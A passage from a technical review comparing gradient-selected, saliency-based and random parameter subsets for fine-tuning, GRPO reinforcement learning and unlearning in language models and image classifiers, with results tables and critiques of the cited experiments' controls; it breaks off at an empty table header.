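Ilin and colleagues come closest to meeting the last two criteria, but they ran each comparison only once. They would need to test more random draws before the advantage of their smallest weights over random ones could count as evidence that selection matters.

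A layer-matched random subset would be most informative in the experiment of Ha Xuan and colleagues, where activation norm performed best with a mask concentrated in the late layers. If random components with the same layer profile scored close to 0.539, that would suggest the late layers are a good place to learn this output format and the activation measurements were unnecessary. If they stayed near 0.433, that would suggest the activations identify particular components worth training.

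## Why random subsets work in supervised training and fail in reinforcement learning

Nearly all the fine-tuning comparisons so far used supervised training, where random subsets often did almost as well as localized ones. Sehanobish and Lovering compared random and gradient subsets under both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Random subsets came close to gradient subsets in most of the supervised experiments but learned almost nothing under reinforcement learning.

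The method attaches LoRA matrices to every linear layer, freezes $A$ at its random starting values, and trains only $k$ entries of $B$. Because $B$ starts at zero, changes to $A$ cannot affect the output at first. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 9.3 percent on GSM8K when 1,600 trainable entries were spread over both matrices, compared with 61.2 percent when all 1,600 were in $B$.

A mask selects entries either uniformly at random or by taking those with the highest absolute mean gradient or Fisher score. The gradient ranking uses 50 training examples and takes less than ten seconds on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The $B$ matrices of Qwen2.5-1.5B have 20.6 million entries, so a mask of 10,000 entries covers 0.05 percent of them.

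### How GRPO learns from groups of answers

The reinforcement learning method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model samples several answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the gradient for a group of $R$ answers as

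$$\hat g = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \hat A_i\,\psi_i$$

where $\hat A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$ and $\psi_i$ is the gradient of its log-probability. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one answer out of four is right. The right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about such groups, which offer no contrast to learn from.

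Sehanobish and Lovering sampled four answers per question. In their main GSM8K comparison, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B got 9.5 percent of the questions right. If every answer had that chance of being right, a group of four would contain both right and wrong answers with probability $1 - 0.905^4 - 0.095^4$, or about 0.33. The rest, at least two thirds of the groups, would contribute no gradient, and that share would be larger if some questions are much easier than others. In supervised fine-tuning, every example contributes a gradient.

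### Supervised results

In their main supervised comparison, Sehanobish and Lovering trained models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and averaged accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks and five seeds. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 61.6 with the random subset, 61.9 with the gradient subset and 62.4 with full LoRA. Across six models, the gradient subset scored 0.3 to 0.9 points higher than the random one.

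These gaps would be small even if random entries had learned nothing, because the benchmarks left little to gain. Full LoRA raised Llama-3.2-1B's average only from 53.9 to 54.8, and 50,000 random entries left it at 53.9. The random subsets were also at a disadvantage because LoRA multiplies $BA$ by a factor proportional to a setting called $\alpha$, which was 32 for random subsets and 1,024 for gradient subsets. The same change in $B$ therefore had 1/32 as much effect on the model with a random subset.

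GSM8K leaves more room for accuracy to differ between subsets. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 5,000 trainable entries in the supervised rows and 10,000 in the GRPO row. The magnitude subset contains the entries of $B$ where the product of the pretrained weights and $A$ is largest.

| Model and training | Untrained | Random | Mean gradient | Fisher | Magnitude | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
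| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised | 9.5 | 13.2 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised | 62.1 | 62.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 37.6 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 69.4 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 34.2 | 62.8 |

On Qwen3-4B, random entries gained 40.6 of the 43.8 points that full LoRA gained, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B they gained almost nothing, even though the training was supervised. So Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with the clearest GRPO result, is an exception to the rule that random subsets work in supervised training. The budget is probably part of the reason. When Sehanobish and Lovering trained the same model on another instruction set, random entries matched full LoRA only at a budget of 500,000.

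In one supervised test, the differences between the random and gradient subsets were too small to rank them reliably. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on reasoning examples and tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. With 5,000 trainable entries, the random subset scored 37.4 percent, the mean-gradient subset 35.6 and the Fisher subset 33.3, compared with 36.6 for full LoRA. With 50,000 entries, both gradient subsets scored 38.9 and the random subset still scored 37.4.

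Random subsets had a stronger success with a vision-language model trained on MathVista, a set of math problems with images. Training random entries raised its accuracy from 62.5 to 66.4, compared with 67.8 for gradient entries and 66.9 for full LoRA. The random and gradient masks did about equally well even though their placements were nearly opposite, with 84 percent of the random mask's entries in the language part of the model and 73 percent of the gradient mask's in the vision part.

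### GRPO results

Under GRPO, the gap on GSM8K was 54 points. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 18.8 with 10,000 random entries, 43.6 with gradient entries and 41.4 with full LoRA. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.8 untrained. After training on the same kind of problems, it scored 55.2 with random entries and 74.4 with full LoRA.

The 54-point gap on GSM8K may overstate the gradient subset's effect on reasoning. Another comparison in the paper lists the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B at 44.5 percent instead of 9.5. Training random entries damaged the model if 44.5 is right, but had no effect if 9.5 is right. Divergence measurements support the second reading. After GRPO on MATH, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the untrained model was 0.004 for random entries and 0.324 for gradient entries. Two such different scores for one model suggest that accuracy depends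 heavily on the prompt or the answer format. The grader extracts the final number after a marker, so part of the 54-point gap may come from learning to put the answer there. Qwen2.5-3B scored 62.1 percent untrained and 70.6 after training the gradient subset, while training random entries changed its score by at most 0.4 points. That gap of about 8 points is a better guide to the effect on reasoning.

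### How much of the gradient a mask keeps

One possible explanation is that random entries miss most of the gradient. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, a masked update lowers the loss by about $\eta \lVert M \odot g \rVert^2$. The share of the full update's immediate benefit that the mask retains is therefore its share of the gradient energy, the sum of squared gradients:

$$\rho(M) = \frac{\sum_i M_i\, g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

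A uniform random mask includes each parameter with probability $k/d$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho(M)] = \frac{\sum_i (k/d)\, g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2} = \frac{k}{d}$$

whatever the gradient looks like. Taking the $k$ largest gradients gives the highest possible share for that gradient.

In the eight-weight example from the second section, the squared gradients add up to 0.823. The gradient subset, weights 4 and 2, contributes 0.36 + 0.25, or about 74% of the total. A random pair contributes 25% on average. The magnitude subset, weights 1 and 5, contributes only about 0.3%, so a plain gradient step on it would barely lower the loss.

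A random mask of 10,000 of the 20.6 million entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B captures an expected 0.05 percent of the gradient's energy. Gradient subsets capture much more but still leave out most of it. Sehanobish and Lovering found that the top 0.1 percent of entries in an early layer held 4 to 8 percent of the layer's total energy, 40 to 80 times as much as a random subset of the same size.

But this calculation can't explain why random entries do worse under GRPO, because their expected share of the gradient energy is $k/d$ under both kinds of training. To first order, a learning rate $d/k$ times as large also makes up for the lost energy, which fits the very high rates that Xu and Zhang needed for random masks. An explanation therefore has to account for why a higher rate doesn't work under GRPO.

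### Updates that add up and updates that cancel

Gradient energy is measured at a single step, but training takes thousands. Suppose one entry has a gradient of 0.1 at every step and another has a gradient that alternates between +1 and −1. The second has a hundred times the energy, but after a hundred steps of plain gradient descent the second entry is back where it started, while the first has kept moving in one direction.

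If an entry's gradient has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across steps, then after $T$ independent steps at learning rate $\eta$, the consistent part has moved the entry by $\eta\mu T$ and the noise has moved it by about $\eta\sigma\sqrt{T}$. The ratio of the two is $\sqrt{T}\mu/\sigma$, which doesn't depend on the learning rate. Raising the rate therefore helps an entry with a weak but steady gradient, but not one whose gradient is mostly noise. With 2,000 steps, the ratio is 4.5 if $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.1 and 0.45 if it is 0.01.

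Sehanobish and Lovering measured three properties of the gradients on GSM8K. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions over which the gradients spread. Cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients at different steps point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Accumulation efficiency shows how much of the movement survives when the steps are added together. For $T$ steps of equal length with pairwise cosine $c$, the length of the sum divided by the sum of the lengths is

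$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (T-1)c}{T}}$$

which approaches $\sqrt{c}$ when $c$ is positive and $T$ is large. For $c = 0.87$ this gives 0.93, the value they report for supervised training of the smallest model.

| Model and training | Effective rank | Cosine similarity | Accumulation efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised | 2.3 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 24.4 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised | 4.0 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
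| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 6.6 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 2.7 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supervised | 12.6 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 5.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

Sehanobish and Lovering argue that supervised gradients keep pointing in the same few directions, so training almost any subset makes progress. In their account, GRPO gradients mostly cancel, and only entries whose gradients keep the same sign contribute to learning. The contrast is weaker for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned, and the gaps between random and gradient subsets were also smaller on instruction-tuned models. They limit their claim about GRPO to base models, which have had no such tuning.

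The cosine figures support this account better than the rank figures do. Effective rank under GRPO is ten times its supervised value in the smallest model, less than twice that value in the two larger base models, and below it in the instruction-tuned model. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* finds that GRPO gradients often occupy a subspace of only two dimensions. Both findings could hold if each step's gradient lies in a small subspace that changes from step to step. The cosine figures don't fully fit the account either, because by accumulation efficiency, GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter base model (0.78) looks more favorable to random subsets than supervised training of the instruction-tuned model (0.73).

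The Fisher score's success is also evidence against the idea that consistent sign is decisive. If it were, the mean gradient should select much better entries than the Fisher score, which also rewards gradients that alternate in sign. But the mean-gradient subset scored 64.2 on GSM8K and the Fisher subset 63.2, and with only 1,000 entries, the Fisher subset led by 62.4 to 58.4 on MATH-500 in the 3-billion-parameter model.

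Sehanobish and Lovering compute both scores from the ordinary supervised loss on worked solutions, even when they then train with GRPO. A gradient mask therefore contains information from the solutions, while GRPO training on a random mask uses only rewards. Computing the scores from GRPO gradients would show how much of the gradient mask's advantage comes from the solutions.

### A synthetic test of the two signals

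To isolate the mechanism, Sehanobish and Lovering built a small network with one hidden layer and a LoRA adapter whose $B$ matrix has 1,024 entries. In the version that imitates supervised training, the target differs from the starting network by a dense rank-two change, so every entry of $B$ receives some useful gradient. In the version that imitates reinforcement learning, the target is a $B$ matrix in which 5 percent of the entries are large (standard deviation 0.3) and the rest are near zero (standard deviation 0.01). They averaged the results of each version over ten seeds.

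In the second version, about 51 large entries hold roughly 98 percent of the target's squared size. A random mask of 51 entries would include only two or three of them. Random selection has to fail because the designers concentrated the signal in a few entries. The test shows that a concentrated signal is enough to make random subsets fail, but it doesn't show that GRPO produces such a signal.

The two versions differ in training procedure as well as signal. The first uses Adam and clean gradients, while the second uses plain gradient descent with added noise, clipped gradients and batches of four. Training on each target with each procedure would show whether concentration or noise causes the failure.

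### Whether reinforcement learning needs particular entries

Random subsets have worked in reinforcement learning elsewhere. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, discussed in the third section, found that training a random 1 percent of the weights of a 0.5-billion-parameter model could match full fine-tuning. That subset has about 5 million weights, 500 times as many as the largest random mask Sehanobish and Lovering tested. Random subsets may fail in reinforcement learning only when they are very small.

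Unsuitable settings may also contribute to the failure in reinforcement learning. In that sweep, Sehanobish and Lovering tried budgets from 1,000 to 10,000 and values of $\alpha$ from 32 to 4,096, and random entries never learned. With an optimizer from the Adam family, raising $\alpha$ acts much like raising the learning rate, so the sweep covers roughly a 128-fold range of learning rates. Xu and Zhang's best learning rates for random masks were 1,000 to 50,000 times the rate for full fine-tuning. Sehanobish and Lovering also report that random subsets moved about as far as gradient subsets but hardly changed the model's predictions. However, solutions under random masks tend to lie further from the starting weights, so random subsets would be expected to do worse at the same distance.

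A tiny budget doesn't prevent reinforcement learning from working if each trained number can move many weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91 percent on GSM8K by changing only 13 numbers. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the formula for the method, TinyLoRA:

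$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,Q\,V^T, \qquad Q = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

Training changes only the numbers $v_i$. The matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed, while $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of the pretrained weight matrix, which finds the directions in which that matrix acts most strongly. No task data is used to choose these directions, so a method can succeed with very few trained parameters without using task gradients to select them. However, this method isn't a random mask, and its success is only weak evidence about training scattered entries of the weight matrix.

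*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changes only 5 to 30 percent of the parameters even when it can change all of them, and that the changed sets overlap across seeds, training data and algorithms much more than chance would predict. The changes occur at similar rates in nearly all parameter matrices, whereas the gradient masks of Sehanobish and Lovering have 70 to 98 percent of their entries in the first five layers.

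Sehanobish and Lovering also checked which entries of $B$ moved during full LoRA training. The squared movement of a top-gradient entry was 1.4 to 2.1 times that of a random entry under GRPO, and 0.24 to 0.46 times under supervised training. They read the GRPO figure as evidence that learning concentrates on the selected entries. But for Qwen2.5-1.5B those entries are 0.05 percent of the total, so even at twice the average they account for about 0.1 percent of the squared movement. The gradient mask found entries that are enough for learning when all others are frozen, but full training mostly changes other entries.

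### Random support in sparse image classifiers

Random selection can also do clearly worse in supervised training when the network starts from scratch. *AC/DC on a Budget* (Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which most weights are zero. It builds on AC/DC, a method that alternates between sparse phases, which train only the weights in the current pruning mask, and dense phases, which train all weights before pruning the smallest again. The paper's variant, ARC, replaces each dense phase with one that trains the current weights plus the removed weights with the largest gradients, measured on five small batches of images at the start of the phase.

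They justify the choice with the energy argument above, that no other set of removed weights of the same size captures more of the gradient. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, a ResNet18 with 90 percent of its weights removed reached 74.45 percent accuracy with ARC, which added 10 percent of all weights in each phase, and 74.70 percent with AC/DC. Training a fixed random subset in place of the dense phases gave lower accuracy than choosing the subset by gradient.

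Nittala and colleagues also found that many removed weights sit near zero but receive large gradients as soon as training includes them, and these are the weights that enter the next mask. This is one reason the choice matters here, since a random draw includes many other weights instead. ARC also makes a new choice at every phase, so if the random subset stayed the same throughout training, part of the gap could come from never trying other weights. In their GPT-2 experiments, ARC chose weights separately within each layer, so random draws with the same number of weights per layer would have been a layer-matched control.

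### Placement without a mechanism

Neither study tests a subset chosen by analyzing how the model performs a task. Sehanobish and Lovering use "circuits" to mean the entries that help most with learning at a given budget, not a part of the model's computation. When a gradient subset beats a random one, this shows that placement matters, but activation patching or circuit discovery might not have found the same entries, and the model might not have used them before training.

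The random masks are uniform, so even the placement result may show only that the choice of layers and component types matters. The value matrices of the attention layers contain 0.9 percent of the entries of $B$ but received 21 to 39 percent of the mean-gradient mask. A uniform random mask puts 77 percent of its entries in two of the three matrices of each MLP block, and the gradient masks mostly avoided those two matrices. A random mask with the same number of entries in each matrix as the gradient mask would separate the effect of choosing matrices from the effect of choosing entries within them. The magnitude subset, which uses no task data, reached 34.2 percent under GRPO, almost halfway from the random subset to the gradient subset. Masks made of whole rows of $B$, selected by similar scores, reached 33 to 43 percent. Both did much better than random entries and much worse than single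 entries selected by gradient, so the choice of layer and matrix probably accounts for some of the gain and the choice of individual entries for the rest.

*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) notes that subsets other than the gradient subset may also support learning. It also separates the question of whether the Fisher score finds the weights where gradients concentrate at one moment from whether a fixed mask of those weights can support a whole run of reinforcement learning.

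Where random subsets fail, the gradient subset is the control that a localization claim has to beat. A patching-based mask that reached 60 percent on GSM8K under GRPO would far exceed random entries at 9.8 percent, but it would fall short of the 64.2 percent reached with a ten-second gradient scan. The order can reverse in supervised training, where the Fisher subset came last in Ha Xuan and colleagues' experiment.

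## Unlearning with saliency, magnitude and random masks

Localization looks better suited to unlearning than to learning a new task, because unlearning aims to change one thing and leave everything else as it was, and frozen weights can't drift. Limiting the update could therefore help whichever weights the mask selects. Some unlearning methods clearly need a limit, including the simplest, gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set. Its loss has no upper bound, so training for too long can ruin the whole model.

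A short calculation shows when a mask can help. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the forget loss for weight $i$, and $h_i$ the curvature of the retain loss, which measures how fast that loss rises as the weight moves away from its current value. Moving each weight by a small amount $\Delta_i$ raises the forget loss by about $\sum_i g_i\Delta_i$ and the retain loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\Delta_i^2$. The cheapest way to raise the forget loss by $F$ is to move each weight in proportion to $g_i/h_i$. If only the weights in a set $S$ can move, the cost to the retain loss is then

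$$\frac{F^2}{2\sum_{i\in S} g_i^2/h_i}$$

Adding a weight to $S$ makes the sum larger and the increase in retain loss smaller, so freezing weights can't improve an update that balances forgetting against retention. Freezing can improve a plain gradient step, which moves each weight in proportion to $g_i$ regardless of the effect on the retain set. Suppose weight A has a forget gradient of 1 and a retain curvature of 10, while weight B has 0.5 for both.

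| Update | Rise in retain loss when the forget loss rises by 1 |
|---|---|
| Balanced update of A and B | 0.83 |
| Gradient step on B only | 1.00 |
| Gradient step on A and B | 3.24 |
| Gradient step on A only | 5.00 |

A mask that selects weight B reduces the damage of a gradient step by about 70 percent, while a mask that selects A, the weight with the larger forget gradient, increases it by half. A mask may therefore beat an unmasked update just by freezing weights that matter for the retained data, without locating the unwanted knowledge in the model.

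### SalUn's threshold on the forget gradient

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, introduced an unlearning mask that uses only the forget gradients. They compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set once, before unlearning starts, and let a weight change only if its gradient is large enough:

$$M_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |g_i| \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By default the threshold $\tau$ is the median, which leaves half of the weights trainable. The SalUn mask is therefore a gradient subset with a far larger budget than the masks in the fine-tuning comparisons. With the mask in place, SalUn unlearns by random labeling, which means training the model on the forget images with wrong labels and on the retained images with correct ones.

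They compare each unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget images, using four percentages: the error rate on the forget images, the accuracy on the retained images, the accuracy on test images, and the score from a membership inference attack, which predicts whether an image was in the training data. The average gap is the mean of the four absolute differences. The table shows the results when they added the mask to four unlearning methods and made a ResNet-18 forget a random 10 percent of the images in CIFAR-10. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed if the forget images had never been in the training data.

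| Method | Average gap, no mask | Average gap, mask | Test accuracy, no mask | Test accuracy, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeling | 7.15 | 1.15 | 92.83 | 93.93 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 3.78 | 2.37 | 94.06 | 89.89 |
| Influence unlearning | 4.06 | 3.57 | 93.20 | 88.67 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 | 4.06 | 94.01 | 94.24 |

The mask reduced the average gap every time, and again when 50 percent of the images were removed. But for fine-tuning and influence unlearning, it brought the forget error closer to the retrained model's while moving test accuracy more than four points away from the retrained model's 94.26. Freezing half the weights should not make fine-tuning on the retained images lose accuracy, so the masked and unmasked runs probably used different settings. For random labeling, about 96 percent of the improvement came from the membership inference score, which fell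 from 37.36 to 14.39, compared with 12.88 for the retrained model. The mask did not bring the forget error closer to its target.

None of these comparisons shows that the choice of weights matters, because the masked update also changed fewer weights than the unmasked one. The number of trainable weights had a large effect by itself. When Fan and colleagues made an image generator forget airplanes, a mask that left 10 percent of the weights trainable failed to remove the class, while one that left 90 percent trainable removed it but reduced the quality of the other images. They also searched for the best percentage of trainable weights, a setting that the unmasked methods don't have.

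The SalUn paper compares its gradient mask with a random mask, but only by showing sample images from the same generator. With the random mask, some airplane prompts produced noise and several other classes looked worse. This suggests the gradient mask is better for image generation, but the comparison doesn't include scores or the number of random masks drawn, so we can't tell how often a random mask would have done as well.

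### Replacing the saliency mask with a random one

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison for image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and made it forget one class at a time, for ten classes per dataset and three seeds per class. All runs used the same loss, learning rate and number of epochs, and differed only in which weights could change: the half selected by SalUn, a uniform random half, the half with the highest Fisher scores, or all of them.

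In all four versions the model stopped predicting the forgotten class, so Habbati and colleagues tested whether the network's internal features still distinguished it. To measure prototype recovery, they averaged the features of five images from the forgotten class and counted how many other images of that class were closer to this average than to the averages of the other classes. They also used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's features, to test whether the class could still be separated from the others. The table gives prototype recovery in percent.

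| Weights that could change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| Fisher mask | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| All weights | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two masks are equivalent, since the test may have been too weak to detect a real difference. Habbati and colleagues therefore fixed a margin of 5 percentage points in advance and tested whether the difference was above −5 and whether it was below +5. On CIFAR-10, the SalUn and random masks passed both tests (p < 0.001). The result was inconclusive on CIFAR-100 (p = 0.08), where recovery varied so much between classes that a conclusive test would have needed about 40 classes.

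The CIFAR-10 result is weaker than it looks, because none of the updates moved recovery far from the original model's 94.3 percent, so it can't be used to distinguish the masks. Recovery is more informative on CIFAR-100, where it fell from 67.9 percent to between 25 and 28 percent with all four updates, but the test there lacked power.

On the linear probe, the SalUn and random masks differed by 0.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. The 5-point margin is too wide here, because SalUn differed from the retrained model by only 6.2 and 5.1 points. But the differences between the masks are small even compared with those gaps, and they are the best evidence that the two masks do equally well.

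Habbati and colleagues also varied the share of trainable weights from 10 to 70 percent, but only for three classes. SalUn and random masks differed little on CIFAR-10 and more on CIFAR-100, but neither was consistently better on either dataset. Most of the evidence is therefore for masks that leave half the weights trainable, and random subsets would be expected to do well at that size. The comparison between SalUn and random masks also omits accuracy on the retained classes, where the benefit of SalUn leaving other weights unchanged should appear.

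They report as further evidence that the SalUn mask, the random mask and the unmasked update mostly moved a forgotten class to the same wrong label, and attribute this to the geometry of the features. The three agreed for all ten classes on CIFAR-10 and for six of the ten on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, each forgotten class became the next one in the dataset's order, so airplanes became automobiles, automobiles became birds, and trucks, the last class, became airplanes. On CIFAR-100, apples became aquarium fish and bicycles became bottles, which are also the next classes in order. The training labels were therefore probably shifted by one position and not random, in which case the three gave the same results because they were trained on the same labels.

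### Gradient concentration as an explanation

To explain why the masks tied, Habbati and colleagues measured where the forget gradient lies before applying any mask. The last two blocks of the network and its output layer held about 92 percent of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81 percent on CIFAR-100. They argue that the gradient confines every update to the late layers, so the mask has little influence. They also report that 92 percent of the weights SalUn selects on CIFAR-10 are in those layers.

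But these layers hold about 94 percent of the network's weights, based on the paper's figures for the share of each block that the mask keeps. A random mask would therefore put about 94 percent of its budget there, slightly more than SalUn does. These layers contain 92 percent of the gradient, so the gradient is not concentrated in them. SalUn keeps 67 percent of the weights in the first block and 48 percent in the last.

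The measured overlap between the SalUn and random masks does not support the explanation either. It matched the chance value to within 0.0005 at every budget, which Habbati and colleagues take as a sign that SalUn's choice is no different from a random one, but any fixed mask would overlap a random mask at about the chance rate. A uniform random mask that includes half the weights includes, on average, half of the weights in the other mask, even if the other mask is every weight in the first layers.

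Overlap between the masks for different classes is more useful. At a budget of one half, the SalUn masks for two different classes of CIFAR-10 had an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.397, compared with 0.333 by chance. This means that the two masks share 57 percent of their weights, compared with 50 percent by chance, so they differ almost as much as random masks do, although Habbati and colleagues describe such masks as highly overlapping and nearly independent of the class. The masks could differ because they are specific to the class or because they are mostly noise. Computing the mask twice, from separate halves of one class's images, would distinguish these possibilities.

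An experiment in the same paper contradicts part of the concentration account. Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the output layer and trained only the remaining 24.8 percent of the weights. The model still stopped naming the forgotten class, with forget accuracy between 0 and 4 percent, so unlearning the output doesn't require training the late layers. Prototype recovery on CIFAR-100 was 59.0 percent, compared with 25.5 percent for SalUn. At least on this measure, the choice of layers had a large effect, and the choice of which half of the network's weights to train had hardly any. This is the second explanation in the first section, a favorable spread over layers, although the budgets in this test were not equal.

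### WAGLE's two-level attribution

SalUn ignores the retain set when it selects weights. Jia and colleagues designed WAGLE to take both sets into account. They multiply the weights $\theta$ entry by entry by a vector $\epsilon$ and ask how the forget loss changes once the model has readjusted to the retained data:

$$\ell_f(\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon)) - \ell_f(\theta^*(\mathbf{1})), \qquad \theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \ell_r(\epsilon\odot\theta)$$

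The upper level is the change in the forget loss $\ell_f$, and the lower level is the minimization of the retain loss $\ell_r$. Solving this for every weight would be far too slow. Jia and colleagues approximate the change to first order and treat the curvature of the retain loss as one constant $\gamma$ for all weights, which gives the score

$$S_i \propto \theta_i g_i - \frac{1}{\gamma} r_i g_i$$

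where $g_i$ and $r_i$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses. The mask takes the weights for which $S_i$ is largest in absolute value. The approximation is a rough one. If the model really refitted the retained data exactly, it could undo any rescaling of a weight by dividing that weight by the same factor, and every score would be zero.

The constant $\gamma$ determines what the score measures. Jia and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$ for two of their four tasks, which multiplies the second term by a million. For a weight of 0.01, the second term is then larger whenever the retain gradient exceeds $10^{-8}$, so the ranking probably follows the product of the two gradients. For the other two tasks they set $\gamma$ to $10^4$ and $10^6$, and the score reduces to weight times gradient, one of the quick controls from the second section. WAGLE therefore approximates two different rules,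 and a good result on one task is little evidence for the rule used on another.

The main test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented author profiles, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned on those profiles. The model had to forget 10 percent of the profiles. The forgetting score averages the error rate on the forget set, 1 minus the textual overlap with the original answers, a membership inference score, and 1 minus the p-value of a test for a difference between the forget and retain sets. The retention score averages accuracy and textual overlap on the retained profiles, real authors and world facts. Higher is better for both scores.

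Jia and colleagues combined each mask with three unlearning losses. Gradient difference (GradDiff) raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the original answers as examples to avoid. Preference optimization (PO) trains the model to answer with a refusal such as "I don't know". Before unlearning, the model scored 0.245 on forgetting and 0.904 on retention. Each cell gives the forgetting score, then the retention score.

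| Mask | GradDiff | NPO | PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 0.516, 0.812 | 0.958, 0.562 | 0.723, 0.889 |
| Random | 0.495, 0.809 | 0.955, 0.423 | 0.719, 0.877 |
| Magnitude | 0.249, 0.902 | 0.267, 0.896 | 0.588, 0.473 |
| Wanda | 0.275, 0.882 | 0.329, 0.863 | 0.663, 0.706 |
| LoRA | 0.317, 0.866 | 0.940, 0.680 | 0.722, 0.867 |
| WAGLE | 0.535, 0.813 | 0.960, 0.619 | 0.742, 0.894 |

WAGLE had the highest forgetting score with every loss, but random masks scored only 0.005 to 0.04 lower. We should expect a small gap, because Jia and colleagues found that WAGLE works best when it updates 80 to 95 percent of the weights, and a random mask of that size is almost the same as no mask. If two independent masks each cover 80 percent of a model, their intersection is about two thirds of their union.

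The magnitude mask retained much more under GradDiff and NPO because it hardly unlearned anything, with scores close to those of the untouched model. Under PO it did worse than the random mask on both measures. If this mask also updated at least 80 percent of the weights, it is surprising that freezing the smallest ones stopped unlearning almost completely. The smallest weights may be the easiest to retrain, as experiments by Ilin and colleagues suggest, or the magnitude mask may have had a smaller budget. The main text describes a search for WAGLE's budget but gives none for the controls.

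WAGLE did better on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge questions. Under GradDiff it had a higher error rate on those questions than the dense update (0.687 against 0.656) and kept more general knowledge, with an accuracy of 0.553 against 0.446 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The untouched model scored 0.582. The magnitude, Wanda and LoRA versions all did worse than WAGLE on both measures. This is the clearest success in the paper, but the comparison has no random mask, so we can't tell how much of the advantage over the dense update comes simply from freezing some of the weights.

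With 80 percent of the weights selected, WAGLE selected a larger share from the value and output matrices of the attention layers and from the MLP blocks. A random mask with the same share of each matrix would show whether this distribution explains WAGLE's lead on TOFU. A mask takes about four minutes and an unlearning run about 30, so testing several random masks would be practical.

### Locating the layers that look up facts

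*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) makes the strongest claim for localization in unlearning. It argues that most localization methods find the wrong part of the mechanism. It builds on an account of factual recall in which early MLP layers look up facts about a subject and add them to the residual stream, and later components extract the requested fact and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching (a gradient estimate of activation patching) score components by their effect on the output, so they tend to select the extraction components. Training those components may suppress an answer but leave the fact in the model, where a rephrased question or a little retraining can recover it.

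To locate the lookup layers, they trained linear probes on the activations after each layer to predict which sport an athlete plays. Probe accuracy rose quickly in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they took the MLP blocks of those layers as the localized subset. For CounterFact, a set of varied facts on which probes don't work, they first found the components that write directly to the output, then the MLP blocks that affect the output mainly through those components.

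Guo and colleagues compared this subset with the two output-based localizations, a random set of components, a random set of MLP components, all MLP blocks and the full model. The located subsets and the random sets had equal numbers of parameters, about 1.1 billion in one CounterFact experiment. The table shows accuracy after the models unlearned the sport of every basketball player. "Multiple choice" is the accuracy on the unlearned facts when the question is worded differently, so lower is better.

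| Trained parameters | Forget set | Other facts | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
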